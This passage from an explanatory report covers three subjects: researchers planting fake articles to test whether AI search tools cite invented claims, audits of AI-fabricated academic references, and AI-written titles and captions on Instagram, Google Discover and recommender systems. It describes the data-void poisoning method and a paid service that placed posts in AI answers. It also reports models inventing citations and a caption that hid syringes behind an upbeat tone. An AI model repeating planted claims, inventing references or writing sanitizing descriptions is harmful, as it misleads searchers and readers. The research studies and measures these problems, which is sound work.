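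The articles contained markers, such as the 94.7% figure and a fictional report number, so the researchers could count separately how often a tool cited one of their pages and how often a marker appeared in its answer.

| Planted topic | Tools that cited it within a week | Answers citing it | Answers containing a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cactus Gravity Protocol | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| AI replacing junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |
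| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |

The percentages leave out tools that never cited the topic and the days before each remaining tool's first citation. Across all ten tools and the whole week, roughly 40% of answers about the protocol cited a planted page.

All four English-language tools cited the protocol but used the articles very differently. After its first citation, Grok cited them in 94% of its answers and included a marker in 53%. Perplexity cited them in 37% and never included a marker. Google AI included a marker in 6% and ChatGPT in 10%. These rates don't show how often a tool endorsed the protocol, because an answer that quoted the 94.7% figure with a warning would have counted the same as one that presented it as fact.

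### Why some inventions spread less

*AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026), a news report on the study, said in its summary that other topics "mostly didn't land". That fairly describes the keyboard and the programmer statistic, especially on the English-language tools, where Perplexity cited the statistic and no tool cited the keyboard.

The paper also reports a larger follow-up with a different result. The team invented ten more things, including a snack shop, a theme park and a television show, and posted only three articles about each. For nine of the ten, at least three tools cited the planted articles. Of all 2,100 answers, 32% cited a planted article and 29% contained a marker. The only complete failure was an aroma storage box. When the researchers looked at the answers, the tools seemed to have misread the product's name or rewritten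 it as something else, so they never selected the right articles.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the programmer statistic did badly because it competed with everything already written on the subject, whereas the protocol filled a data void. They add that the topics differed in the kinds of question asked, so they can't isolate one cause.

Nobody had written about the keyboard either, so its poor results need a further explanation. Its full name, the Polar Coordinate Split Ergonomic Mechanical Keyboard, is mostly ordinary words, and the questions were about comparisons and buying advice, so a search would probably have found plenty of pages about real keyboards. The follow-up results fit this explanation, since the three inventions that reached the fewest tools were all household products or toys (the storage box, a smart door latch and a blind-box toy).

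### Where the page was, and what happened after deletion

The choice of site made a large difference. For five real but little-known travel destinations, the team posted one article on a site that AI tools often cited and a matching one on a site they rarely or never cited. The often-cited site produced the first result every time. The best of the other sites needed 20 articles before any tool picked one up. Forty articles on the team's self-hosted WordPress site got no citations in a week.

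A false claim on a personal site can still spread if no other pages compete with it. The BBC journalist's joke article about himself ranked the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs and put him first. His site normally got very little search traffic, but Ray quotes his report that Google and ChatGPT repeated the claim within 24 hours, though Claude didn't. Probably no one else had published such a ranking, whereas the destinations already had other pages about them.

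The team removed all 27 original articles after 11 days and kept asking questions for four more days. Citations fell, but Doubao, a Chinese tool, was still citing the deleted protocol articles when the experiment ended. The researchers think saved copies or a slow index update could explain this.

New pages could appear in AI answers much faster. In a separate test, the team paid a company that sells visibility in AI answers $14 to promote a fictional imaging technique. The company delivered 13 posts within 28 minutes of payment. An hour later, Doubao cited one of them in an answer that contained the markers. This was a single purchase, so it is little evidence of how often such services succeed.

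### What planted claims can't measure

The citation rates don't measure how often accidental hallucinations spread, because Liu and colleagues chose sites that the tools already favoured, wrote in a format meant to attract citations, and then asked about things that nobody else was likely to look up. A hallucination on an obscure company's website has none of these advantages, but it may concern something that many people search for, such as a Google update, and it may stay online for years.

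The study also covers only the retrieval route. The main experiment lasted 15 days, which is too short for a new model to learn anything from the articles, and the researchers deliberately left training out. Testing the training route would mean leaving a false claim online for a year or more, which would increase the risk that someone believes it.

Because of that risk, some researchers have avoided the subjects where errors could do the most harm. Liu and colleagues excluded health, finance, politics and public safety. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) dropped an invented medical regimen because it could hurt people who came across it outside the experiment. Osmanovic Thunström chose a medical subject, after consulting physicians and patients about how to limit the damage. Despite her precautions and the jokes in the preprints, Cureus published a paper that described bixonimania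 as an emerging condition.

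## Citations to papers that do not exist

The bixonimania preprint cited in Cureus was a hoax, but readers could open it. Many other recent articles cite papers that nobody wrote. A reference has a fixed format, and a language model can fill it with a plausible title, journal and list of authors whether or not the paper exists.

Invented references are also easier to count than most hallucinations. Checking a medical claim takes expertise, but a cited paper either exists or doesn't, and large databases list most of the papers that do.

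### From a chatbot's answer to a database entry

In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) examine a typical AI-written reference. It credits Schleider, Abel and Weisz with a 2022 article on single-session interventions for mental health that doesn't exist. All three are real researchers who have published together, and Schleider has studied such interventions in teenagers. The volume number fits the year. The DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give an article, starts like others from the same journal but doesn't link to anything.

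Language models often cite papers that do not exist when they write without looking up sources. In an experiment that Naddaf and Quill describe, GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews on mental-health disorders. Nearly 20% of its 176 references were fabricated, and 45% of the rest contained errors, often a wrong DOI.

Even careful authors can leave a fake reference in a paper. In an interview by 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, recalls using a chatbot to polish a commentary. He checked every reference because he knew that chatbots hallucinate, but a journal editor still found a fake one that the chatbot had added.

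If the journal publishes the article, its references spread to other databases. Publishers deposit reference lists with Crossref, an organisation that registers DOIs and shares the records. According to Slashdot's *Researchers discover a new form of scientific fraud*, Crossref and the database Dimensions rely on what publishers send, while Google Scholar seems to extract references mainly from the article's text. Google Scholar therefore probably doesn't need the deposit.

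A citation index then tries to match each reference to a paper it already holds. If there is no match, Google Scholar can create an entry from the reference alone, as the librarian Aaron Tay explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (2025). The entry has the label "CITATION" and a count of citing papers, but usually no abstract or link to the text. Tay points out that such entries are useful for real works that Google Scholar can't reach, such as print-only books. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, two open databases, appear to show only references that they can match.

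Matching can also count a garbled reference to a real paper as a citation of that paper. Google Scholar alerted the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac that a dental journal had cited him. The cited title resembled one of his preprints, but the reference named Nature as the journal, though he had never published the preprint there, and the DOI didn't lead to it. One of the dental paper's authors told Naddaf and Quill that a language model had suggested the corrupted reference. The journal has since corrected the reference.

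Another author who searches for the title may find the "CITATION" entry and take it as proof that the paper exists. Tay notes that library software can turn an invented reference into what looks like a catalogue record, with an option to request a copy. Some readers ask the supposed authors instead. Inside Higher Ed's *Journal submissions riddled with AI-created fake citations* describes a professor who asked Charles Hodges and Stephanie Moore for their 2023 paper on online learning to share with students, but they had written no such paper.

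### A phantom paper with 43 citations

In December 2025 Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh and a journal editor, received a manuscript that cited him for a paper he never wrote. The reference gave the title as "Education governance and datafication" and the source as the European Educational Research Journal, 2021. Williamson has published in that journal and works on those subjects.

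Williamson searched Google and found the same title with a co-author, Nelli Piattoeva, a different journal and the year 2022. He and Piattoeva had written together before, but they hadn't written this paper either. He then searched Google Scholar, where, he writes in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026), "things went Zombieland". By the time Tay examined the entry, it had 43 citations.

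The false citation may not have started with a chatbot. Some of the papers that cite it are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and Tay suspects that people caused at least some of the errors by garbling or merging real references. But he warns that the citing papers come from poor-quality sources whose dates may be wrong. The two versions of the citation that Williamson quotes are dated 2021 and 2022, so a paper that really appeared in 2019 could hardly have cited either.

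The differences between the versions suggest that copying doesn't explain all of the citations, because someone who copies a reference from another paper usually copies the journal and page numbers too. Tay thinks the 43 citations are probably a mix of copied references and new variants that models hallucinated and Google Scholar merged into one entry.

Tay also asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper. It answered that the paper existed, but the page it pointed to was from another journal and only cited the paper. A paid version sometimes found a social media post exposing the fake, but its answer changed with the wording of the question. ProPublica had the same problem with the fictional oil company.

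People can spread citations to a nonexistent paper without AI. The publisher Elsevier once made up a reference to show authors how to format theirs. *The mystery of the phantom reference* reports that nearly 400 articles in the Web of Science database cited it, and *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019) reports that the count had passed 500 by 2019. Anyone counting references that AI made up therefore has to separate them from older human mistakes.

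### An audit of 111 million references

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of references that failed to match a real paper before ChatGPT's release, and how much that share rose afterwards. The study covered 111 million references in 2.5 million papers dating from January 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from three preprint archives (arXiv for physics, mathematics and computing, bioRxiv for biology, and SSRN mainly for social science) and from a random 10% sample of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical journal articles.

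They first dropped the 18.2% of references that had no title. They then searched for the remaining titles in a combined copy of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, allowing for small differences. For example, two titles matched if they differed by three or fewer single-character edits. This step matched 95.1% of references.

GPT-4o-mini then removed unmatched references to news articles, reports and other non-academic material, which left 2.33% unmatched. It also re-extracted titles that software had misread, and a second search reduced the share to 1.54%. Finally, the team looked up the remaining titles on Google Scholar.

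Many of the references that still had no match were probably real. Some had formatting errors, and others cited journals that the databases don't cover. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share of such references was fairly stable, so the team treated it as a baseline and counted only the excess as hallucinated. In simplified form:

invented references in a month = all references that month × (unmatched share that month − unmatched share in November 2022)

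The full calculation is a regression that also holds the mix of cited journals constant. Otherwise, a shift towards citing obscure journals could look like a rise in hallucinations.

| Archive | References examined | Estimated invented share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
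| PubMed Central | 19.2 million (10% sample) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The estimate for all of 2025 is 146,932 invented references. The figure is less exact than it looks because the data stop in August and the team projected the remaining months with an exponential growth curve. Even without further growth, four more months at August's level would add about 51,000, so more than a third of the total is projected.

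The monthly estimates have better support. Eight students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each of the four archives. In Zhao and colleagues' supplement, the share of these references found not to exist matches the statistical estimate for every archive, within sampling error.

The method can't show that a model wrote any particular reference. The evidence that AI drives the increase is its timing and a pattern on arXiv, where subfields with more signs of AI writing in their abstracts also had more invented references (a correlation of 0.44).

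Most of the increase came from papers with only a few unmatched references. On arXiv, the proportion of papers with some unmatched references, but no more than 10%, rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the proportion with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. Removing the papers with the highest proportion of unmatched references would leave most of the invented references in place.

Invented references also give credit unevenly. Where Zhao and colleagues could link a supposed author to a real person, that person had published 68.8% more papers than authors named in comparable real references. Other supposed authors don't exist. *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Maiberg, 2026) reports on non-existent researchers with names like Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen.

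### What screening catches

arXiv's moderators don't systematically check references, but they do reject many weak papers. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 rejected submissions and found that by August 2025 about 2.2% of their references were invented, 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. Even so, they estimate that 78.8% of invented references got through.

Journals didn't remove most of the invented references either. The team checked the published versions, in PubMed Central, of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references. An estimated 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

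That figure covers only accepted papers, and journals may stop many other invented references by rejecting submissions. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the Review of International Political Economy, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. Grounded AI, which sells reference-checking software, says it flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published work.

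### Why a second audit found far fewer

Topaz's experience with the fake reference led him to audit nearly 2.5 million PubMed Central papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. He and his colleagues published the audit in The Lancet in May 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), they verified 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate about twice as many fabricated references for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone.

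Even so, the increase in Topaz's audit is steep. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. By 2025 it was one paper in 458, and in early 2026, for which the audit covers only seven weeks, it was one in 277.

To compare the audits fairly, we need a rate per reference from about the same time. At the end of 2025, Topaz's team found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. The papers in the audit had about 39 verified references each, or roughly 393,000 per 10,000 papers, so:

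51.3 ÷ 393,000 ≈ 0.013%

Zhao and colleagues' rate of 0.27% is about 20 times higher. It is about 65 times the overall average (4,046 fabrications among 97.1 million references), but that average includes 2023, when invented references were much rarer.

The gap probably comes largely from which references each team could check. Topaz's team looked up references by DOI or PubMed number, compared each record with the reference, and then searched other databases for suspicious titles. This left out about 28 million references without a usable identifier, 23% of the total. Invented references are probably more common in that group, because a paper that doesn't exist has no DOI of its own. Nobody has measured how many of them were invented, but a little over 1% could account for the whole gap.

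A reader's comment under Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes a materials science article with at least nine apparently invented references, one credited to "J. Doe" and "J. Smith". Their DOIs lead nowhere. The audit could miss this article because its journal isn't in PubMed Central.

The teams also treated doubtful cases differently. Topaz's team flagged individual references, so it used several filters to avoid accusing authors wrongly. Its system had a precision of 91%, meaning that 91% of the references it flagged were fabricated. This figure doesn't measure how many fabrications the system missed. Zhao and colleagues didn't have to judge individual references, so their estimate can include cases too uncertain to flag. It can also include references to real papers whose titles a model reworded heavily,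 and references that have become harder to match since 2022 for some other reason. The students' check suggests that such cases don't explain most of the excess.

A hand-checked sample from Nature also suggests that Topaz's figure is too low. Naddaf and Quill report that Nature and Grounded AI screened more than 4,000 publications from 2025, and that Nature's reporters then checked the 100 most suspicious. At least 65 cited a publication that didn't seem to exist. That is about 1.6% of all the publications screened, seven times the share in Topaz's audit for the same year, and the reporters didn't check a few hundred others the software had flagged as carrying some risk. However, the sample covered all subjects, and some fields use AI more than biomedicine does.

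Topaz's count is best read as a minimum, and Zhao and colleagues' figure is a better guide to the scale. Both teams found that the sharpest rise began in mid-2024. Topaz's team suggests the rise came then because papers written with AI took 100 to 200 days to get through journals. This can't be the full explanation, because invented references rose at the same time in preprints, which don't face that delay. Zhao and colleagues suggest that authors also began to use AI search and research assistants that assemble references automatically.

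Neither team blames AI for every fabricated reference. Topaz's team also points to paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts. The team found the same two authors on 11 papers in one surgical journal, with 15 fabricated references on subjects ranging from gene editing to gut bacteria.

### The most copied inventions can pass as real

Zhao and colleagues' last step, the Google Scholar search, becomes less reliable as more papers cite the same invented titles. They accept a title as real if Google Scholar has a "CITATION" entry for it with at least three citations, or if the exact title appears in at least three records. They need a rule like this because many real works have no other trace online. The threshold of three also keeps a newly invented title from passing when Google Scholar has indexed only one paper that cites it.

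But the audit will miss a made-up paper if several authors have copied the citation. "Education governance and datafication" has 43 citations, well above the threshold, so the audit would count it as real. The team found a similar rise over time with a threshold of two, but no threshold of this kind can catch the most cited fake papers. The estimate is therefore too low, and the error will grow if authors keep copying these citations.

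The team also measured how often references lead only to citation-only entries in Google Scholar. The share has risen steeply since 2024 on arXiv, with the same pattern in the other three archives. Some of these entries stand for real works that Google Scholar hasn't found, but that doesn't easily explain a sudden rise. The rise doesn't prove that authors are copying citations from one another, because a single newly invented citation can also create an entry.

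A safer check would ignore citations and look for direct evidence of the work, such as its full text, a DOI that leads to the right title, or a listing on the contents page of the journal issue. For Williamson's phantom paper, the contents page would show that it wasn't in the issue, however many papers cited it. Old books and small local journals would be harder to confirm, and an automatic system would wrongly reject some of them.

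### Automatic checks and false alarms

Software flags many real references as suspicious. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked the references by hand and found problems in 33, ranging from works they couldn't trace to wrong authors or DOIs.

| Tool | Problem references caught, of 33 | Good references wrongly flagged, of 71 |
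|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary papers, where far fewer references are bad. Suppose 27 of 10,000 references are invented, which is the PubMed Central rate. At the rates in this test, Hallucinator would catch about 24 of them and wrongly flag more than 3,900 good ones. The test is small, and some errors came from misreading PDFs, so the real numbers could be quite different. Still, a journal couldn't reject papers based on the tool's flags alone.

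*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, started with 464 suspect references and, after checks by hand, confirmed only 30 as hallucinated. One of the 30 listed a real paper with the correct venue but replaced all the authors with other prominent researchers in the field. A search for the title alone, like the one Zhao and colleagues used, would have treated this reference as real.

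Larger conferences now check references with both software and people. According to Naddaf and Quill, the company GPTZero screened more than 700,000 references in submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, and sent 9,000 of them, from about 1,000 manuscripts, for manual checking. The organisers rejected the manuscripts in which they confirmed a hallucinated reference but wouldn't say how many there were. Badalova and Mayr report that ACL 2026, a conference on language technology, found references to non-existent work in more than 100 papers it had already accepted.

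The problem had grown quickly in language technology research. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with hallucinated references at three of the field's leading conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers were at the most recent conference.

### Rejection, correction or retraction

arXiv has also announced one-year bans for people caught submitting careless AI-generated work, partly in response to fake citations, according to the blog Chuniversiteit. Tay notes that its policy is aimed most clearly at works that don't exist and that a slightly wrong publication year is a different kind of error.

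Publishers' responses vary more. Springer Nature told Naddaf and Quill that it withdraws submissions with hallucinated references. Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision if the errors don't affect the conclusions or suggest wider misconduct.

Publishers have done much less about papers that are already out. Retraction Watch reports that more than 98% of the affected papers in Topaz's audit had seen no correction, retraction or other action when his team checked in February 2026. In a commentary on the audit, the former journal editors Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara argue for retracting any paper with a hallucinated reference. They write that authors are responsible for the whole paper, and that the threat of retraction might make them check more carefully.

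Topaz disagrees. He would retract papers whose conclusions depend on fabricated references, such as a 2025 surgery article in which 18 of the 30 references checked were fake. But 91% of the affected papers in his audit had only one or two fake references, and he thinks many were honest mistakes that publishers could correct. Correction seems proportionate when a reference only adds background, but it is harder to defend for a review article, where the references are the evidence. Review articles in the audit had 57% more fabricated references per paper than other articles.

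A correction to one paper doesn't reach authors who have already copied the reference. Topaz's team therefore wants indexing services to attach warnings to the records, so that anyone who looks up the paper can see the problem. The team also recommends that publishers check references before peer review, when removing a fake is still easy.

Software can also prevent invented references while a model is writing. Tay describes a design in which each retrieved document has an identification code, and the model may cite only that code. Ordinary software checks that the code belongs to a retrieved document and then inserts the full reference from the database. The model never writes an author's name or a title, so it has almost no chance to invent one. This works best with a fixed collection of known papers, because an open web search can return pages that cite nonexistent papers.

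### Real papers that do not support the claim

None of this ensures that a cited paper supports the sentence that cites it. A model can cite a real study for a claim that isn't in it, or overstate a tentative finding. Zhao and colleagues think such errors are more common than citations to papers that don't exist, and Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, called the fabricated references in Topaz's audit the "tip of the iceberg".

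Researchers miscited each other long before chatbots. Tay cites a 2003 estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that only about 20% of people who cite a paper have read it. So a high rate of miscitation today wouldn't by itself show that AI was the cause. An audit would need a baseline from before ChatGPT, like the one Zhao and colleagues had for missing titles. To get one, somebody would have to check many old claims against the papers they cite.

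That comparison is much harder than looking up a title. The checker needs the full text, which may be behind a paywall, and has to find the relevant passage and decide whether it supports the claim fully, partly or not at all. Human and software judgments often differ on this, as Agnoli and colleagues found with Google's health answers. Some newer tools distinguish whether a source exists from whether it supports the claim. *MuninAI* (2026) describes one called CiteTracer.

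Demanding more references from a chatbot may not help. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had four AI systems write 36 academic-style documents under different instructions. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references. Under looser instructions, the systems more often made unsupported claims instead, which a reference checker cannot detect.

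## Instagram's machine-written titles, and generated metadata in recommendation and advertising

On 9 December 2025, 404 Media's *Instagram Is Generating Inaccurate SEO Bait for Your Posts* reported that Instagram was writing headlines for users' posts without their knowledge, and that the headlines were appearing in Google's search results.

### Titles that users never saw

The author Jeff VanderMeer posted an untitled video of a rabbit eating a banana. It appeared in Google with the headline "Meet the Bunny Who Loves Eating Bananas, A Nutritious Snack For Your Pet". The first half describes the video fairly, but the second half adds feeding advice that a clip of one rabbit can't support.

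A library in Massachusetts advertised a reading of one of VanderMeer's books. The headline for its post began "Join Jeff VanderMeer on a Thrilling Beachside Adventure", so a searcher could easily think the author would be there.

Brian Dang, who photographs cosplayers in Seattle, got a longer description as well. Social Media Today reproduces the text, which calls the city's cosplay photography "a treasure trove of inspiration" and invites people to find out how to recreate the looks. Dang told 404 Media that he "would not write mediocre text like that" and objected that a headline could advertise people in a way they wouldn't describe themselves.

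Engadget's *Instagram is generating SEO-bait headlines for its users' posts* reports the clearest factual error. Sam Chapman, who works at Engadget, had posted about Bloomhunter, a board game he created. The generated description called the game Floramino, which is someone else's puzzle game on Steam, and added that "the demo looks fun".

Journalists and annoyed users picked out these examples. Nobody outside Meta, Instagram's owner, knows how many posts got such titles or how many of the titles were wrong.

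On each post's page, Instagram put its generated headline in the title element, a line of code that names the page for browsers and search engines. The description was in a separate field labelled "text", which seems to be part of the page's structured data, the machine-readable code that Griffin also used for his fact-check label. Engadget confirmed this with Google's testing tool. The headline and description were both separate from the post's alt text, a description that Instagram generates for people with low vision.

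A title element is much more likely to reach people than Griffin's label was. Google (2021) reported using title elements as the headlines of search results about 87% of the time, and Google's *Influencing your title links in search results* says that people often choose which result to click mainly by its headline. Since the headline appears above a link to the user's own post, a searcher would naturally assume that the user wrote it, and Dang's description even included his account name.

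Google told 404 Media that it hadn't generated the headlines and took the text directly from Instagram. Meta then confirmed that it had recently started using AI to write titles for posts in search results. It said the titles help people understand the content and, like all AI-generated content, "may not always be 100% accurate". Meta spokesman Andy Stone also mocked 404 Media for its own clickbait headlines, but Pixel Envy's *Generative Clickbait, Brought to You by Google and Meta* points out that this doesn't challenge the reporting.

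Users could turn off search indexing but apparently not the machine-written titles alone, so a photographer who wanted people to find his work through search would have had to accept the titles. Since 10 July 2025, professional Instagram accounts have had a privacy setting called "Allow public photos and videos to appear in search engine results", which is on by default, according to PPC Land. Engadget found that switching it off seemed to remove all indexing. Users could also make the account private or change it to a personal one, afaqs reports, though search engines may take time to drop posts they have already indexed.

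### What Google asks of other sites

Google asks website owners to focus on accuracy when they automatically generate content, including titles, descriptions, structured data and alt text. By October 2026 it also told them to fact-check AI content, including metadata, by hand before publishing, as Southern (2026) reported in *Google Tells Sites To Fact-Check AI Content Before Publishing*. Under a separate rule (Google, 2025), everything in a page's structured data should also be visible on the page. If Instagram's descriptions were structured data and appeared only in search results, Instagram wasn't following that rule.

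Meta could hardly pay staff to check the title of every public post, but it could show each title to the person who made the post. Chapman would have noticed the wrong game immediately.

Google has stricter rules for online shops. Its Merchant Center help page, *AI-generated content*, requires shops to put AI-written product titles and descriptions in special fields, with a code showing that a trained model produced them. Software that receives the product data can then tell AI-written descriptions from human-written ones. The code records only where the text came from, so a false description with the right code still meets this requirement.

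### Google's own headlines in Discover

Google was also writing headlines for Discover, a personalised feed of articles in its phone app and on the home screens of many Android phones. In December 2025, Sean Hollister of The Verge found AI-written headlines of about four words there, above journalists' stories. Ars Technica had warned readers not to expect Valve's Steam Machine to be priced like a console. The Decoder reports that Discover's headline was "Steam Machine price revealed", although the price was still unknown. 9to5Google had advised that a faster type of wireless charger made little difference, but Discover gave the article the false headline "Qi2 slows older Pixels".

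Google first called its AI headlines a "small UI experiment", according to Android Authority. By January 2026 it had made them a feature, which it told Hollister (2026) "performs well for user satisfaction" (*Google won't stop replacing our news headlines with terrible AI*). It also denied rewriting anyone's headline, saying the AI text is the heading for a "trending topic" that several sites have covered.

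The layout makes it hard to notice that AI wrote the headline. Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* (2026) explains that a trending topic shows up to three outlets' icons and a label such as "Android Authority +11", and lacks an ordinary story's Follow button. But the large picture comes from the first outlet named and links to its article. According to 9to5Google, the notice that AI generated the text and can make mistakes appears only after a tap on "See more". Readers may therefore blame the outlet for a headline its staff didn't write.

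In January, Discover put the heading "US reverses foreign drone ban" above a PCMag article explaining that the ban had not been reversed. As with the glue on pizza, the model may have picked up the claim from other sites rather than invented it. PCMag had warned that other outlets' headlines were misleading about this, and Google says its headings reflect information from a range of sites. That explanation doesn't fit another of Hollister's examples, in which a Discover heading about a 3D display from the company Leia linked to a story about a different company. He suspects that the system mixed up two articles.

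The feature is separate from a March 2026 experiment in which Google had a language model write new titles for some results in its main search. A Verge headline about Microsoft rebranding its Copilot assistant became "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again". Google told the Columbia Journalism Review that this was a small test and that it had no plans to roll it out (*The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO*, 2026).

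In February, Google (2026) announced an update to make Discover less sensational and reduce clickbait in the feed. In December, Southern (2026) reported in *Google Brings Search's AI Slop Signals To Discover* that the feed also uses signals Google Search developed against low-quality AI content.

Google also seems to be planning more AI text of its own. *Google Is Hiring To Generate AI Content For Discover* (Southern, 2026) describes job listings from October for teams that would generate and recommend such content. *Google Wants Discover To Cover Topics No One Has Written About* (Southern, 2026) describes an internal roadmap that includes a feed that could cover events even if no one has written about them. Like Grokipedia's articles, such items could fill data voids.

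A wrong Discover heading appears in Google's feed, and sometimes in a phone notification, but it doesn't change the publisher's page. Instagram's titles are part of the post's page, so any search engine that indexes the post can pick them up. None of the journalists traced one of these titles into a chatbot's answer or a training corpus.

### How a caption decides who sees an item

Metadata can also affect people who never read it. Recommendation systems choose which posts, films or products to show each person. A large platform can't run its best model on every item for every user, so it usually chooses in stages.

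The platform first gathers information about the item, which may include a caption and tags. Software then turns this information into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that similar items get similar lists. The platform represents each user's interests in the same way. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes systems that encode item metadata like this and match users directly with items.

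The platform first selects the items whose numbers best match the user's. A more precise model then ranks these candidates, typically by predicting which ones the user will click, and the user sees those at the top. The platform records the clicks and uses them to retrain its models. An error in the caption can therefore affect every later stage. It can also keep an item from becoming a candidate, in which case the ranking model never scores it.

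Suppose a novelist posts a video of a rabbit, and a model mistakenly tags it as pet-feeding advice. To keep the arithmetic short, let each embedding have only two numbers, one for pet care and one for books. Real embeddings have hundreds, and usually no single number has such a clear meaning. A common way to measure the match is to multiply the corresponding numbers and add the results:

match = (user's pet number × item's pet number) + (user's book number × item's book number)

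A rabbit owner has the numbers (0.9, 0.1), and one of the novelist's readers has (0.1, 0.9). The video gets (0.3, 0.7) with a good caption and (0.9, 0.1) with the wrong tag.

| Version of the video | Match with rabbit owner | Match with novelist's reader |
|---|---|---|
| Good caption | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Wrong tag | 0.82 | 0.18 |

If the platform considers only items that score above 0.5, the wrong tag swaps one audience for the other. The video itself hasn't changed.

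Suppose 900 rabbit owners selected by the system and 100 readers who already follow the novelist see the wrongly tagged video. If 4% of the owners and 10% of the readers click, the video gets 36 clicks from owners and 10 from readers. About 78% of the clicks come from rabbit owners, so the tag looks right. If the platform uses these clicks to update the video's embedding, it may show the video to even more rabbit owners.

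The click rates, however, are evidence against the tag, since readers were two and a half times as likely to click. A system that compared rates could discover the mistake, but only if enough readers saw the video. Without the 100 followers, there would have been no such evidence. Platforms can reduce this problem by showing some items to people outside the predicted audience, though some of these recommendations will be poor.

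Even then, clicks show only whether people are interested. Rabbit owners may enjoy watching a rabbit eat a banana whether or not the video is good feeding advice. Researchers have studied such loops in simulations, where they can also test source bias, the tendency of some ranking systems to favour AI-written text.

A single label can determine whether Instagram recommends an account's posts. In 2026, Instagram began requiring accounts that feature an AI-generated person to carry an "AI-generated profile" label. It treats posts from these accounts as "non-recommendable" if they lack the label, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*. This example involves a disclosure rule rather than a hallucination.

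### Captions that leave out the problem

In *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems*, Pinterest researchers Herlihy, Xi and colleagues (2026) point out that giving a model a generated text summary of each image can be cheaper than giving it the image itself. The model's tags then lack anything the summary omits, such as writing inside the picture.

Herlihy and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to caption a photo of used syringes. Given a plain request, it accurately described discarded bottles, syringes and scattered trash. When the instructions included "use a positive, uplifting tone where possible", it wrote a caption inviting people to join a movement for "a cleaner, healthier planet" and didn't mention the syringes. The researchers call this sanitization.

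A cheerful caption can be harder to catch than a crude one. Software that checks captions for harmful language would find nothing wrong with this one, because the problem appears only when the caption is compared with the photo. A recommender relying on the caption could then show the photo to families looking for clean-up events. The demonstration used one image. Herlihy and colleagues don't measure how often this happens or report that Pinterest used such a caption in its service.

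*RAG-VisualRec* (2025) presents a public dataset for film recommendation research in which a language model wrote the plot synopses. The paper warns that a synopsis can depart from the known facts about the film or contradict itself. It proposes having other AI models score each synopsis, so that a recommender can drop the bad ones or give them less weight. The paper calls this a toy study and doesn't compare recommendations with and without the check, so it is unknown whether bad synopses changed any recommendations or whether the check would have helped.

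Some recommenders have a language model write the recommendations directly, which adds the risk that the model will make up a product or film. According to the *Trustworthy Recommendation* survey, traditional systems avoid this because they rank items from a fixed list. But an item on the list can still have a false description, such as an entry for Bloomhunter that describes Floramino.

Nobody appears to have tracked a wrong, model-written caption on a live platform from the first recommendation through to retraining. Each step is well understood, but we don't know how often errors survive all of them or whether the errors grow. Platforms hold the data that could answer both questions, while outsiders can see a caption but not the embedding, the rejected candidates or the list of people who saw the item.

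### Errors about a person

A recommender can also be wrong about the user. Anyone who watches the rabbit video can correct its mistaken tag. But if the platform infers that everyone who clicked on the video owns a rabbit, only those users know whether that is true, and they may never learn that the platform made the guess.

Herlihy and colleagues give examples of the second kind. They asked GPT-4o for fashion recommendations for a 25-year-old stock trader, and it suggested men's clothes, although they hadn't mentioned the trader's sex. When they asked for travel advice, it told a user named Ali to make sure his passport was valid for six months, but told a user named Michael only to organise his documents.

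A wrong tag on a video can lead the platform to infer the wrong interests for a viewer. If a reader of the novelist clicks on the wrongly tagged video, the platform may record an interest in pet care and start showing pet-food adverts. Correcting the tag later won't necessarily remove that interest, because the platform may have stored it separately. A correct tag can also lead to a wrong inference, for instance when someone watches rabbit videos for a child's school project.

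### How a label places or withholds an advert

Advertisers select people by their inferred interests (behavioural targeting) and pages or videos by their content (contextual targeting). Many also use brand-safety tools, which label content so that adverts don't appear beside subjects such as violence or drugs.

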